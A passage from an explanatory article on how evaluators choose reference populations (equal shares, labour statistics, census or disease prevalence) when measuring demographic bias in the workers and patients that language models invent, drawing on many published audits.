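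In one pair, two people compete for an interview as a field service technician. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted that the privileged candidate would get it, citing documented discrimination, but recommended the other candidate. GPT-5.5 treated the two as equal both times. Bhargava and colleagues measure the difference as follows:

separation = share of equal answers when recommending − share of equal answers when predicting

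Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average separation of the six models, at 0.55. It treated the candidates equally in 79% of recommendations, which implies that it did so in about 24% of predictions. GPT-5.5 had the lowest, at −0.14, partly because some recommendation prompts required it to pick one candidate. Without that instruction, its separation was 0.02.

A high separation means that a model responds differently to the two questions, not that its predictions are accurate, since the score doesn't compare them with official statistics. In the education cases, three models' predictions tended to favour the disadvantaged candidate, and these counted towards separation just as predictions of discrimination did. The scores also depend on phrasing. Removing a single word such as "should" or "likely" from a simplified prompt changed a model's average by up to 0.46, which is nearly as large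 as the best model's score.

The standard for recommendations is equal treatment, because the candidates' stated qualifications are identical. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that supporters of affirmative action may want a tie to go to the disadvantaged candidate.

### The case for equal shares

A uniform reference makes no group the default. Jobs in fiction are invented, so a story about a woman who writes software takes no work away from a man. Zheng and colleagues say that a model writing such stories distributes the possibility of being represented in a role, and they argue that treating any group in a society as incompatible with that role needs a justification.

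Outputs may also shape what people expect. Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues (2025), in *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses*, worry that models' job suggestions reinforce assumptions about who can do which work. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, cite research on a different effect, in which generated images become training data for later models and strengthen existing imbalances. Both concerns are plausible, but neither paper measures an effect on people's expectations. As Zheng and colleagues note, showing harm would require evidence of who sees the outputs and how and how much the outputs affect them.

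Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues use a uniform reference. They asked models to suggest jobs for a friend who had lost one, and repeated each request equally often for 25 countries and four sets of pronouns. A model that ignored the pronouns would suggest each job about equally often for each set, so a comparison with equal shares tests whether the model treats otherwise identical requests the same way. That reason doesn't apply when the model invents a character and chooses the gender itself, so using equal shares there needs a separate argument.

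The most obvious objection is inaccuracy. In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini image generator had produced Black Vikings and Asian Nazis without being asked to, and Google suspended the service. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, proved that accuracy and evenness conflict when both apply to the same answers. They measure evenness with entropy, scaled so that 1 means that every group appears equally often and 0 means that only one group ever appears. If a question has *k* possible groups as answers and a share *a* of the model's answers are correct, then:

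maximum evenness = −[a log a + (1 − a) log((1 − a) ÷ (k − 1))] ÷ log k

With four groups, a model that is always correct has an evenness of 0, because it always names the same group. If 70% of its answers are correct, evenness can be at most 0.68. Evenness can reach 1 only when 25% of the answers are correct, the rate expected from random guessing.

The two standards don't conflict when they apply to different questions. Huang and colleagues expect a model to answer accurately when they ask which group has the highest rate of something in US statistics, but to spread its answers evenly across groups when they ask which of four people in a shop is most likely to have stolen something, because you can't tell who stole it from a group's crime rate.

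Another objection is that equal shares depend on how many groups the evaluator lists. Doan and colleagues asked Llama 2 for the gender of people in various jobs and allowed three answers. The average probabilities were 44.1% for male, 27.5% for female and 28.4% for neither. Women's share is 5.8 points below an equal third. If the evaluator drops "neither" and rescales the other two, women's share is 38.4%, which is 11.6 points below an equal half, so the gap doubles without any change in the model.

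Splitting a category has a similar effect. With four racial groups, a uniform reference gives Asian characters 25%. If the evaluator lists East Asian and South Asian people separately, each of the five groups gets 20%, so Asian characters get 40% in total. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by giving equal weight to people instead of categories, so each group gets its share of the resident population. Someone who believes everybody counts equally could therefore reasonably reject a uniform reference.

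### The case for official statistics

Accuracy matters most when someone will act on the output. Shrestha and Srinivasan give the example of health chatbots, where equal shares would be misleading because some risks differ by age and sex. They also point out that computer scientists often count any difference between groups as bias, while psychologists consider a model accurate if it reflects a real difference.

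But official statistics may reflect past discrimination. Zheng and colleagues argue that the make-up of a workforce results from schooling, barriers to entry, hiring practices and discrimination. The 20% figure for women in software development doesn't measure how much each of these contributed, so an evaluator who uses it as a target would have the model reproduce their combined effect.

Workforce figures can reflect an unjust situation, which is a strong objection to using them as a normative reference. The objection has much less force against using them as a descriptive reference, because the figures can still be accurate. The resident population isn't neutral either, since borders, migration and census categories all affect who is in it.

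Some references also look more official than they are. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* takes age and gender directly from United Nations tables, but no equivalent global figures exist for race, so the paper assigns most countries' entire populations to a single racial group and adds up the totals. A gap of a few percentage points between a model's outputs and such a reference could come from these assignments.

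### The same request for a novel and for a workforce simulation

Suppose a publisher and a personnel department each ask a model to generate 1,000 software developers, and each gets 400 women. The publisher wants characters for novels, while the personnel department wants a simulated workforce to forecast how many people will take maternity leave.

If 4% of women developers take maternity leave in a given year, the simulation predicts 16 absences, while a real workforce with 200 women would have 8. For the personnel department, the simulation's 40% share of women is an error because it doubles the forecast, so the right reference is the real workforce.

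No forecast depends on the publisher's characters, so the publisher could aim for equal shares, the shares in the resident population or no target at all, and would have to defend that choice on other grounds. If the novels are meant to recreate a software company in 1975, workforce figures become relevant again, but they have to be from 1975.

A model may be unable to match a reference even when it is the right one. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions can describe a distribution but fail to reproduce it across separate requests. The personnel department would do better to set the number of women itself and state each developer's gender in the prompt.

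Nizam and Davis built a system for image generation that lets the user choose a target, such as equal shares or official statistics, and then writes prompts for each group in those proportions. The results can be hard to check against official statistics, which use racial categories. The researchers measured skin tone instead, so they could report only whether the images had shifted in the expected direction. Once the prompts set the proportions, each group's share of the images mainly shows whether the model followed instructions, not what it would have produced by default.

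## Choosing a reference for the workers a model invents

An evaluator can compare the chefs a model invents with real chefs, the general population, people's beliefs about who works as a chef, or an equal split between demographic groups.

| Reference | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Labour statistics | Who holds the job in one country and year | Informal work, very small occupations, non-binary people |
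| General population | Who lives in a place | Who does the job |
| Beliefs | How male or female a job seems to people | How many men and women do it |
| Equal shares | Nothing, because the evaluator sets the figure | Any fact about workers |

Women are 23% of chefs in the US labour figures that van der Linden and colleagues used. All four models they tested invented mostly female chefs, with the share of women ranging from 59% to 100%.

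| Reference | Women in the reference | Gap for the model at 59% | Gap for the model at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chefs | 23% | +36 points | +77 points |
| All US workers | 47.1% | +11.9 points | +52.9 points |
| US residents | 50.5% | +8.5 points | +49.5 points |
| Equal shares | 50% | +9 points | +50 points |

Every gap is positive, so the models over-represent women among chefs whichever reference the evaluator picks, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the reference. One model makes 59% of its chefs women, which is more than twice the real share but only 9 points above an even split.

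For gender, the general population is almost the same reference as equal shares, because women are about half of residents. For race, the two can differ a lot, because an equal split gives a small group as many characters as a large one. The general population also includes children and retired people, so some evaluators use everyone with a job instead. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), a dataset of AI-generated images, uses the 47.1% figure above to check whether the jobs that the image generator Midjourney depicts as female have a higher share of women than the workforce as a whole. This is a reasonable test of stereotyping, but it doesn't show how many of the generated chefs should be women.

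### Matching a job title with an official category

Most audits of invented workers use figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the share of women in each detailed occupation every year, except for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers. The evaluator has to match each job title in a prompt with one of the Bureau's categories, and some titles have no good match. *Fair in Mind, Fair in Action* (2026) uses aerospace engineers (16.5% women) as the reference for astronauts and "Entertainers, All Other" (63.3% women) for cheerleaders. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* gives no figure for cheerleaders.

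A poor match can create a gap by itself. If women made up 90% of both real cheerleaders and the cheerleaders a model invented, using the "Entertainers" figure as the reference would still produce a gap of about +27 points. Leaving the job out avoids this error but changes which jobs the audit covers. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024), which tested whom models would hire, could match only 30 of its 40 occupations.

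Two tables may disagree even for a familiar job. Women are 46% of US doctors in van der Linden and colleagues' figures and 43.6% in *Fair in Mind, Fair in Action*, so a gap of two or three points may come from the choice of table. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compares generated images with US figures, global figures and an even split, but it used four language models to look up the labour figures. The models returned an average of 3.2 US estimates per profession, with an average standard deviation of about 4 points, and the global estimates varied more. Language models can misreport statistics, so an evaluator who uses them this way should check each figure against the original table.

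### Rescaling GPT-2's answers to the US workforce

In the GPT-2 study described earlier, each of the eight combinations of gender and ethnicity made up an eighth of the imaginary workforce. Kirk and colleagues rescaled each combination to its real size with a weight:

weight = (gender's share of US workers × ethnicity's share of US workers) ÷ 0.125

Suppose that women make up 47% of workers and one ethnicity makes up 10%. The weight for women of that ethnicity is (0.47 × 0.10) ÷ 0.125, or 0.376, so 100 nurses from this group in the raw outputs count as about 38. Multiplying the two shares assumes that women make up the same proportion of workers in every ethnicity. If women made up 52% of this ethnicity's workers, the correct weight would be 0.416, about a tenth higher.

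Kirk and colleagues took the 50 jobs that GPT-2 named most often and found US figures for 44 of them. They used 2019 data instead of 2020 data to avoid the effects of the pandemic. GPT-2's jobs were less divided by gender than real ones. Its share of women was on average 8.7 points above the US figure in jobs where women are under 25% of US workers, and 6.5 points below it in jobs where women are over 75%.

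They also compared in the other direction, asking what share of women are nurses instead of what share of nurses are women. In GPT-2's outputs, 11% of women were nurses, compared with about 4% of working women in the United States. GPT-2's five most common jobs for women covered 41% of the women it generated, while the five most common jobs among real working women cover 17%. For men, the figures were 24% and 10%. By this measure, GPT-2 exaggerated how concentrated women are in a few jobs, even though it had understated the share of women in most female-dominated jobs. Measuring the share of a job's workers who are women requires the people in that job as the reference population, while measuring the share of women who hold that job requires all working women.

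Official figures may exaggerate real clustering too, because they miss much of women's domestic and informal work, as Kirk and colleagues note. This gap also means there is no reference to compare with GPT-2's answers about sex workers.

### Replacing US figures with national ones

A US reference fits van der Linden and colleagues' audit, because their prompts asked for workers in the United States. Kirk and colleagues' prompts named no country. They defended using US data partly by arguing that US sources made up most of GPT-2's training material. That is a reason to expect GPT-2's output to resemble the US workforce, but it has little bearing on whether the US is the right standard for a user in Denmark.

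*Type B Reflexivization as an Unambiguous Testbed for Multilingual Multi-Task Gender Bias* (González, Barrett and colleagues, 2020) tested how much the country matters, using Danish, Swedish, Russian and Chinese. These languages have a genderless possessive that means "his own" or "her own", while the gendered words for "his" and "her" refer to somebody else. If a firefighter in a Danish sentence puts *hendes* ("her") shoes in the closet, the shoes belong to another person. A model that treats them as the firefighter's has made a grammatical mistake, and the researchers could see whether such mistakes depended on the pronoun's gender and the job.

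For each job, researchers measured how much a model's errors rose when the pronoun was feminine, then correlated that rise with the share of workers in that job who were women. A correlation further from zero means that the labour figures better predict the rise in errors.

| Test | Language | National figures | US figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging what a sentence implies | Danish | −0.35 | −0.28 |
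| Judging what a sentence implies | Swedish | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| Translating from English | Russian | −0.31 | −0.20 |
| Translating from English | Swedish | −0.31 | −0.14 |

National figures did better in these four cases, but González and colleagues report no advantage for the other two languages in either test. When they tested models on predicting the pronoun itself, the difference was too small to be significant. Even in the table, the national figures account for only about a tenth of the variation in errors. But an evaluator who used US data for Swedish translation would have seen almost no relationship between the data and the errors, and might have concluded that gender stereotypes played no part.

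The two references often give similar results because the same jobs tend to be male or female in many countries, but the exceptions can be large. Women are 5.7% of painters in the United States and 57% in Russia. González and colleagues also list pathologists as 97.5% women in the United States and 60% in Denmark. A US share that high suggests the figure covers speech-language pathologists, who are therapists, rather than doctors who examine diseased tissue. If so, part of the apparent difference between the two countries comes from comparing different jobs.

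The researchers also couldn't find national data for every occupation. Of 60 occupations, they found figures for 51 in Denmark, 50 in Sweden, 38 in Russia and 10 in China. Some of the Danish figures count graduates instead of workers, and the Chinese ones come from the 2000 census. For some jobs, a US table from the right year may be a better guide than a twenty-year-old national figure.

Changing the reference country can reverse a gap. Women are 61% of general physicians in figures Statistics Finland published in 2020, compared with 46% of US doctors. If 55% of the doctors a model invented were women, that share would be 9 points above the US reference and 6 points below the Finnish one. The choice would hardly matter for carpenters, since women are under 5% of them in both countries.

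### Beliefs about who does a job

Researchers can ask people how male or female a job seems, rather than count workers. Several studies of language models use the 1-to-7 ratings that the psychologists Kennison and Trofe published in 2003. These ratings can show whether a model repeats a stereotype, but they are a poor reference for accuracy, and few people would want a model designed to match them.

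Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, used them to test four models from that year. They wrote ambiguous sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked each model who was late. Across 30 jobs, they compared how often the models linked each job with "he" or "she" against both the ratings and US employment. Their measure was Kendall's tau, which takes every possible pair of jobs and checks whether two lists put the pair in the same order:

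tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Tau is 1 if the two lists agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For "he", tau was 0.67 with the ratings and 0.50 with employment. For "she", it was 0.49 and 0.46.

Kotek and colleagues conclude that the models' outputs matched people's beliefs more closely than the facts. They had expected this, since models are trained on what people write. The evidence is fairly good for "he" but weak for "she", where the two figures are nearly equal. The researchers also chose the jobs because people rate them as typically male or female, which may have made the ratings fit better.

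*Assessing Gender Bias in LLMs* (Bas, 2024) reached the opposite conclusion with five OpenAI models. Bas wrote a sentence about each job, such as one about an accountant who prepares budgets, and made the model answer "male" or "female". All five models' answers were closest to US employment figures, further from the ratings, and furthest from an even split. Bas used the same 2003 ratings as Kotek and colleagues but measured the distance between percentages, while tau measures only agreement in order. Bas also scored the ratings on a list of 404 jobs and the employment figures on a list of 316, so some of the difference may come from the choice of jobs. The two studies don't settle whether models follow beliefs or facts. To settle this, researchers would need to concentrate on jobs where beliefs and employment clearly differ.

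### Fewer men, but in the same order

In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) measured both percentages and order on the same stories. They matched the 2003 ratings with US employment figures for 106 occupations. They asked ten models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write the opening of a story about a person in each job, 75 times per job. The prompt asked for the character's full name, and software inferred the gender from it. The researchers checked 3,000 stories by hand and found that the software was right in 98.8% of them.

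Women were at least 80% of the characters in 35 of the 106 occupations, while men were at least 80% in only five. Men's median share across occupations is 47.3% among US workers and 56.5% on the rating scale, but it was below 20% in every model's stories.

To summarise each model in one number, Chen and colleagues averaged the signed gaps:

mean signed gap = average over all jobs of (men's share in the stories − men's share in the reference)

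All ten models had a negative mean against both references. The table gives four of them, with the gaps in percentage points.

| Model | Mean gap, employment | Mean gap, ratings | Tau, employment | Tau, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −14.0 | −19.4 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o | −19.0 | −24.4 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −17.5 | −22.9 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | −29.2 | −34.6 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

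The two columns of gaps always differ by 5.4 points. The average of the differences equals the difference between the averages, so the mean signed gap is men's average share in the stories minus their average share in the reference. Men's average share is 5.4 points higher in the ratings than in the employment data, so changing the reference moves every model's gap by that amount and can't change which model looks worst.

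For the same reason, the mean can be zero for a model that gets every job wrong. Here are four jobs and three invented models, with the percentage of men in each job:

| | Workforce | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 90 | 50 | 10 | 100 |
| Chef | 70 | 35 | 30 | 100 |
| Teacher | 30 | 10 | 70 | 0 |
| Nurse | 10 | 5 | 90 | 0 |
| Mean signed gap | | −25 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean gap, ignoring sign | | 25 | 60 | 20 |
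| Tau | | 1 | −1 | 0.67 |

Positive and negative errors cancel for both Model B, which reverses the workforce's gender pattern, and Model C, which has no women mechanics and no men who teach. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* avoids this by averaging absolute errors, but that score, like total variation distance, doesn't show which group gained. The signed and absolute averages both count each job equally, however many people do it, which can affect the result.

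Model A resembles what Chen and colleagues found. It has too few men in every job, which puts its shares of men far from the workforce's, but it ranks the jobs from most to least male in exactly the right order. Real models can also do well on one measure and badly on the other. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average share of men is closer to the workforce's than GPT-4o's is, but its order of jobs matches the workforce's much less closely.

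For all ten models, the order of jobs agreed better with the ratings than with employment. The title's "same stereotypes" refers to this result. The difference is small for GPT-4o. Ignoring ties, it put 78% of the 5,565 pairs of the 106 occupations in the same order as the ratings and 77% in the same order as the employment data. The difference is larger for the other models in the table. Chen and colleagues tested whether each tau was above zero, but not whether the tau for the ratings was reliably higher than the tau for employment.

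The official categories may also put employment data at a slight disadvantage. The Bureau groups writers and authors in one category, so employment data can't rank one above the other, as the separate ratings for each job can.

The finding that models write fewer men than people's stereotypes predict is less secure than the finding about order. Chen and colleagues turned each rating into a percentage by subtracting 1 and dividing by 6, so a 4 became 50% men and a 5 became 67%. Someone who rates a job 5 out of 7 may not mean that two-thirds of the people in it are men. A different conversion would change the gaps in the ratings column, but tau would stay the same as long as higher ratings still meant more men.

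An evaluator who needs a realistic workforce should look at the gap between the model's gender shares and the reference shares in each job, because a model can rank the jobs correctly by share of women and still include too few men in all of them. Someone studying whether a model associates nursing with women more than it does carpentry can use the ranking. Ranking doesn't work with a reference of equal shares, because every job has the same reference value.

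Chen and colleagues suspect that the extra women come from the later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. The older GPT-2 XL, which had no such training, made 82% of its characters men. But GPT-2 XL also differs from the newer models in size and training text. A closer comparison suggests more than one cause. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) found that the open model OLMo 3 already wrote more women than US figures would predict before those stages, which then added to the excess.

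### Why the White gap is partly a matter of definition

Official racial categories can overlap, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with gender. The US data in van der Linden and colleagues' audit treat Hispanic as an ethnicity separate from race, so one person can count as both Hispanic and White. The models could also give a character two labels, but did so less than 1% of the time. This difference affects the audit's average gaps, which were −31 points for White workers, −9 for Black, +17 for Hispanic and +12 for Asian workers.

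Suppose a workforce of 100 has 60 White workers who aren't Hispanic, 20 who are both White and Hispanic, and 20 from other groups. The official White share is 80%. If a model reproduces this workforce but labels each Hispanic worker only as Hispanic, its White share is 60%. The evaluator would report a gap of −20 points even though the model's workforce has the same makeup as the real one.

The four average gaps add up to −11 points, largely because of this overlap. If all 11 points came from Hispanic workers who also count as White, the gap against non-Hispanic White workers would be about −20 points instead of −31. This is a rough estimate, but it shows how much the gap depends on who counts as White. Van der Linden and colleagues calculate that about a third of real cooks have overlapping labels. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* avoids the overlap by removing Hispanic workers from the figures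 for each race before comparing those figures with the outputs.

Overlap can't explain the most extreme results. White biologists were 84 points below their real share in Mistral-medium's outputs, and Asian librarians were 82 points above theirs in DeepSeek's. Overlap also doesn't explain the Hispanic surplus, because the official Hispanic figure already includes Hispanic people of every race. Gemini made 99.9% of housekeepers Hispanic, and across the four models the Hispanic share of housekeepers was about 48 points above the labour figure. Gemini's gap would be 75 points if the reference were equal shares for four groups. That is larger than its gap against the labour figure, because Hispanic people hold more than a quarter of these jobs.

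### A model that always picks the likeliest worker

Many of these gaps arise because the models hardly vary their answers, while real occupations are far more mixed. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender. In the median occupation, the more common gender made up 99% of GPT-4's workers and 89% of Gemini's.

This behaviour makes sense if the task is to guess one person's gender. If 80% of software developers are men, the best strategy for guessing the gender of a randomly chosen developer is to always say "man", which is right 80% of the time. Guessing "man" 80% of the time and "woman" 20% of the time would be right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). But a model that uses the best strategy to invent a thousand developers produces a workforce with no women.

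If a model gives every worker in a job the same group, its distance from any reference is simple to calculate:

distance = 1 − that group's share in the reference

For developers, a model that writes only men has a distance of 0.20 from the workforce, and one that writes only women has a distance of 0.80. Both have a distance of 0.50 from equal shares. A model that writes only one group can have a distance of zero only if the reference contains that group alone, and the more even the reference is, the worse the model's best possible score.

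This also means that being closer to labour statistics than to equal shares is weak evidence of realism. Any model that always picks the majority gender will pass that test, even if it has no information on whether the majority is 55% or 95%. This could explain part of Bas's result, since Bas allowed only a one-word answer and found the models closer to employment shares than to an even split.

The gender a model gives most workers in an occupation isn't always the real majority. Van der Linden and colleagues looked at 164 combinations of occupation and model, and in 27 of them most of the invented workers were of the gender that is in the minority in real life. Women replaced men as the majority in 20 of these, including chefs in all four models and doctors in three. In a nearly balanced job, a slight change in the model's preference can therefore produce a large change in the gap. Women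 are 46% of real doctors, so a model that writes only men has a gap of −46 points for women, and one that writes only women has a gap of +54.

Such jumps make averages hard to interpret. Van der Linden and colleagues report that women were modestly over-represented when they averaged the gaps across occupations. They also fitted a curve to the same data, giving less weight to unusual occupations. For a job with 36% women, the median in their list, the curve showed women under-represented by 6.1 points. Both results can be correct, because the average covers every job and the other result describes one point on the curve, where a model that over-represents the majority gender would write mostly men.

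Varied answers don't guarantee a match either. Van der Linden and colleagues measured variety with entropy, which in their version has a maximum of 2 for four racial groups. Gemini averaged 1.26, almost the same as the 1.32 in the labour data, while the other three models scored between 0.62 and 0.83. Yet Gemini had the largest White deficit of the four models on the fitted curve, at 44 points. Entropy doesn't depend on which group has which share, so a workforce that is 60% White and 20% Asian has the same entropy as one with those two figures swapped.

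## Choosing a reference for patients and for people in crime stories

When a prompt asks for a patient with a particular disease, the only people who could be that patient are those who have the disease. They may look quite different from the general population, because many diseases are more common in some groups than in others. The evaluator needs each group's share of patients. Health statistics often give its prevalence instead, which is the proportion of the group that has the disease at a given time. The share follows from the prevalence:

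share of patients = (group's prevalence × group's population share) ÷ (sum of the same product over all groups)

Suppose a group makes up 14% of the population, and a condition affects 3% of the group and 1% of everyone else. In a town of 10,000, the group has 1,400 people and 42 patients, while the other 8,600 people include 86 patients. The group therefore makes up 42 of the 128 patients, or about 33%. This share would be the same if the prevalences were 30% and 10%, because only the ratio between them matters.

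A model that gives this group 33% of its patients is accurate, but a comparison with residents would show a gap of +19 points. The same comparison would show no gap if the model gave the group 14%, even though that leaves out more than half of the patients the group should have. It is also easy to overestimate the group's share, because the group has by far the highest prevalence, yet two-thirds of patients don't belong to it.

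### Models that favour the group with the highest prevalence

Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, introduced a design that several later studies copied. They picked 18 conditions, wrote ten prompts asking for a description of a patient, and ran each prompt 100 times per condition. They took a separate reference for each condition from published US research.

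GPT-4 exaggerated real differences in disease rates between demographic groups. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, is more common in Black people and in women. Of the 1,000 sarcoidosis patients GPT-4 described, 966 were Black and 810 were Black women. In a population that is 14% Black, this share of Black patients would be accurate only if the disease were about 175 times as common in Black people as in everyone else. GPT-4 generally included too few Hispanic and Asian patients, except for hepatitis B and tuberculosis, where it included too many.

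In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in writing before answering. They used the same 18 conditions and the same references, and generated 36,000 patient descriptions. The table gives the median gap across conditions, in percentage points.

| Group | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
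|---|---|---|
| Black | +44 | +31 |
| White | −8.2 | −21 |
| Hispanic | −14 | −8.8 |
| Asian | −4.6 | −4.4 |
| Women | −27 | −23 |

The median gap for Black patients had been +15 in GPT-4's outputs. Docking and colleagues took that figure from the earlier paper and didn't rerun GPT-4 alongside the newer models, so the increase is less certain than the gaps. Their prompts also specified a US population, which the main GPT-4 prompts did not. This difference probably matters little, since Zack and colleagues found that mentioning the United States hardly changed the patients GPT-4 described.

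The largest gap for Black patients in any condition was +81 points, from DeepSeek-R1. For a gap that large, Black people must have been at least 81% of the model's patients with that condition and at most 19% of real ones. The most likely real patient therefore belongs to another group, so the model wasn't simply writing the most likely patient every time, as a model does when it makes every software developer a man.

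DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning suggests an explanation. In a random sample of 20 cases, Docking and colleagues found that the model justified its choice of patient with phrases such as "more prevalent in", without figures. If a model always chose the group with the highest prevalence, that group would make up 100% of the patients in the invented town instead of 33%. Twenty cases are too few to establish that this happened in the thousands of other cases.

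Another possibility is that the models wrote typical textbook cases rather than a representative sample of patients. A teacher might reasonably want one such case. But if nearly every sarcoidosis patient in a course is a Black woman, students may overestimate the risk for Black women and underestimate it for everyone else, as Zack and colleagues warn. Neither study tested whether doctors trained this way make worse diagnoses.

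When Zack and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider how common each disease is in each group, the demographics of the patients it described changed little. It wrote too many women and Black patients for every disease when they told it to avoid bias.

### Heart disease and the share of men

Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025), in *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, used the same prompts for 15 heart and circulatory conditions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o each wrote 1,000 patients per condition. Three of the results show how much the reference matters here:

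| Condition and model | Men in the outputs | Men among real patients | Gap from real patients | Gap from equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure, GPT-4 | 90% | about 50% | +40 | +40 |
| High blood pressure, GPT-4 | 88% | about 49% | +39 | +38 |
| Heart attack, GPT-4o | 93% | about 61% | +32 | +43 |

An evaluator would report the same gap for heart failure whether the goal was accuracy or equal shares of men and women. For heart attacks, aiming for equal shares would make the gap 11 points larger, because more of the real patients are men. GPT-4 wrote too many men in 14 of the 15 conditions, by an average of 30 points. GPT-4o wrote too many men in 11 conditions, by an average of 19 points, and too many women in the other four.

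The share of men among patients depends on the country as well as the disease. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared the outputs of three Chinese models with national surveys in China, where men are 42.4% of people with high blood pressure, 52.3% of those with diabetes and 57.8% of those with hepatitis B. In the outputs of Baidu's Ernie, the figures were 79.2%, 80.8% and 84.3%. The gap narrows from about 37 points for high blood pressure to 27 for hepatitis B because the real share of men rises by about 15 points, while Ernie's rises by only 5. An evaluator who looked only at the gaps might wrongly conclude that Ernie had better information about hepatitis B.

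Liu and colleagues could not find nationally representative figures on the income or health insurance of people with hepatitis B, so they left those comparisons out.

### Existing, new and diagnosed cases

"Patients" can mean everyone who has a disease, everyone who recently developed it, or everyone a doctor has diagnosed with it. A demographic group's share may differ across these populations.

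If the number of new cases is steady, the number of people living with a disease (its prevalence) is roughly the number of new cases per year multiplied by the average number of years people have it. Suppose two groups of equal size each have 100 new cases a year, and people live with the disease for ten years in Group A and five in Group B. At any given time, about 1,000 people in Group A and 500 in Group B have the disease, so Group A makes up 50% of new patients but 67% of existing ones. If Group B's patients die sooner because they get worse care, that worse care reduces their share of a reference based on prevalence.

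The right reference is the share of new cases for a story about someone who has just fallen ill, and the share of existing cases for one about someone managing a long illness. Many prompts don't make clear which applies. In one prompt, Krieger and colleagues used the phrase "a patient presenting with" a condition, which is how doctors describe anyone who arrives with symptoms, whether the illness is new or old. Some of their reference figures come from the US public health agency and others from the National Inpatient Sample, a database of hospital stays. Counting stays means that someone admitted three times in a year is counted three times, which makes sense for a story set on a hospital ward but less sense for one set in a family doctor's office.

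Unequal diagnosis also affects the reference. To find a group's share of diagnosed patients, the evaluator first multiplies the number of patients in each group by the proportion doctors have diagnosed. Suppose doctors in the invented town have diagnosed 40% of the 42 patients in the smaller group and 80% of the other 86. That gives about 17 diagnosed patients in the smaller group and 69 outside it, so the group makes up about 20% of diagnosed patients, compared with 33% of all patients.

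| Reference | The group's share |
|---|---|
| Residents | 14% |
| People with the disease | 33% |
| People with a diagnosis | 20% |

A model that draws 20% of its patients from the group would match the diagnosis records exactly, so an evaluator using those records would see no gap. But the model's figure would be 13 points below the group's share of people who are actually ill. Arrest records cause the same problem when police treat groups differently.

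An evaluator who knows which group doctors tend to miss can work out the direction of the error. Krieger and colleagues cite evidence that doctors miss or delay diagnoses of heart disease in women. If the heart-failure figures come from diagnoses, women's true share of patients is probably higher than the reference, which would make GPT-4's 40-point excess of men an underestimate. For a disease that doctors miss more often in Black patients, the correction would instead make the excess of Black patients smaller. Missed diagnoses alone are unlikely to explain o3-mini's median gap of 44 points, though, because halving the diagnosis rate in the invented town moved the reference by only 13 points.

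Language models could make this problem worse. Krieger and colleagues also took 50 real patient notes, changed only the patient's gender, and asked GPT-4o for a diagnosis. It ranked the correct diagnosis lower for women in eight cases and lower for men in three. The differences were modest, at most about three places in a list of possible diagnoses. But if hospitals came to rely on such a model, its mistakes would enter the diagnosis records, which evaluators might then use to test the next model.

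A survey that tests a random sample of people for a disease avoids this because it includes people no doctor has diagnosed. Such surveys are expensive and don't exist for many rarer diseases.

### Comparing patients with the general population

In *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, Veenhuizen and O'Malley (2025) asked two OpenAI models for 250 British patients each, without specifying age, sex or ethnicity, and compared the results with the 2021 census of England and Wales. Men were 64.7% of one model's patients and 92.8% of the other's, compared with 49% of residents. Neither model generated a patient under 25 or over 56. The second model used only nine different full names for its 250 patients.

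The census describes all residents, but medical students will treat the residents who seek care. Comparing the models' patients with the census therefore can't measure how far they are from real patients. Some conclusions still hold. People aged 60 and over make up 24% of residents and are probably a larger share of patients, because older people generally need more medical care. The models wrote no patients in this age group, so the true gap is probably wider than the −24 points measured against the census. A general patient population is also very unlikely to be 93% male.

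The result for young people is less clear. Under-25s are 29% of residents, but small children see doctors often and healthy young adults seldom do, so under-25s could make up more or less than 29% of patients. A medical school that wants its practice patients to reflect British society could still choose the census as its target, and the 29 points would then measure how far the models are from it.

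The general population can also be the right descriptive reference for a simulated patient if the prompt gives no sign that the person is ill. Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, gave four inexpensive models short profiles stating a person's race, gender identity, income and relationship status, and had them fill in a depression questionnaire as that person. The models completed the questionnaire 28,800 times, covering 120 combinations of those characteristics.

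The questionnaire is scored from 0 to 24, and higher scores mean more severe symptoms. Because the profiles already state each person's group, the comparison uses average scores. Keough took the reference from a national health survey that gives the questionnaire to a representative sample of US adults. The survey doesn't record gender identity, so Keough excluded transgender profiles here. The models' average score was 6.99, compared with 2.98 for US adults. In every group with a reference, the simulated average was 2.8 to 5.5 points too high. About 18% of the simulated people reached the usual threshold for moderate depression, compared with 7.5% of adults.

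Keough then tried other reference populations, with very different results:

| Reference population | Average score | Models' average minus reference |
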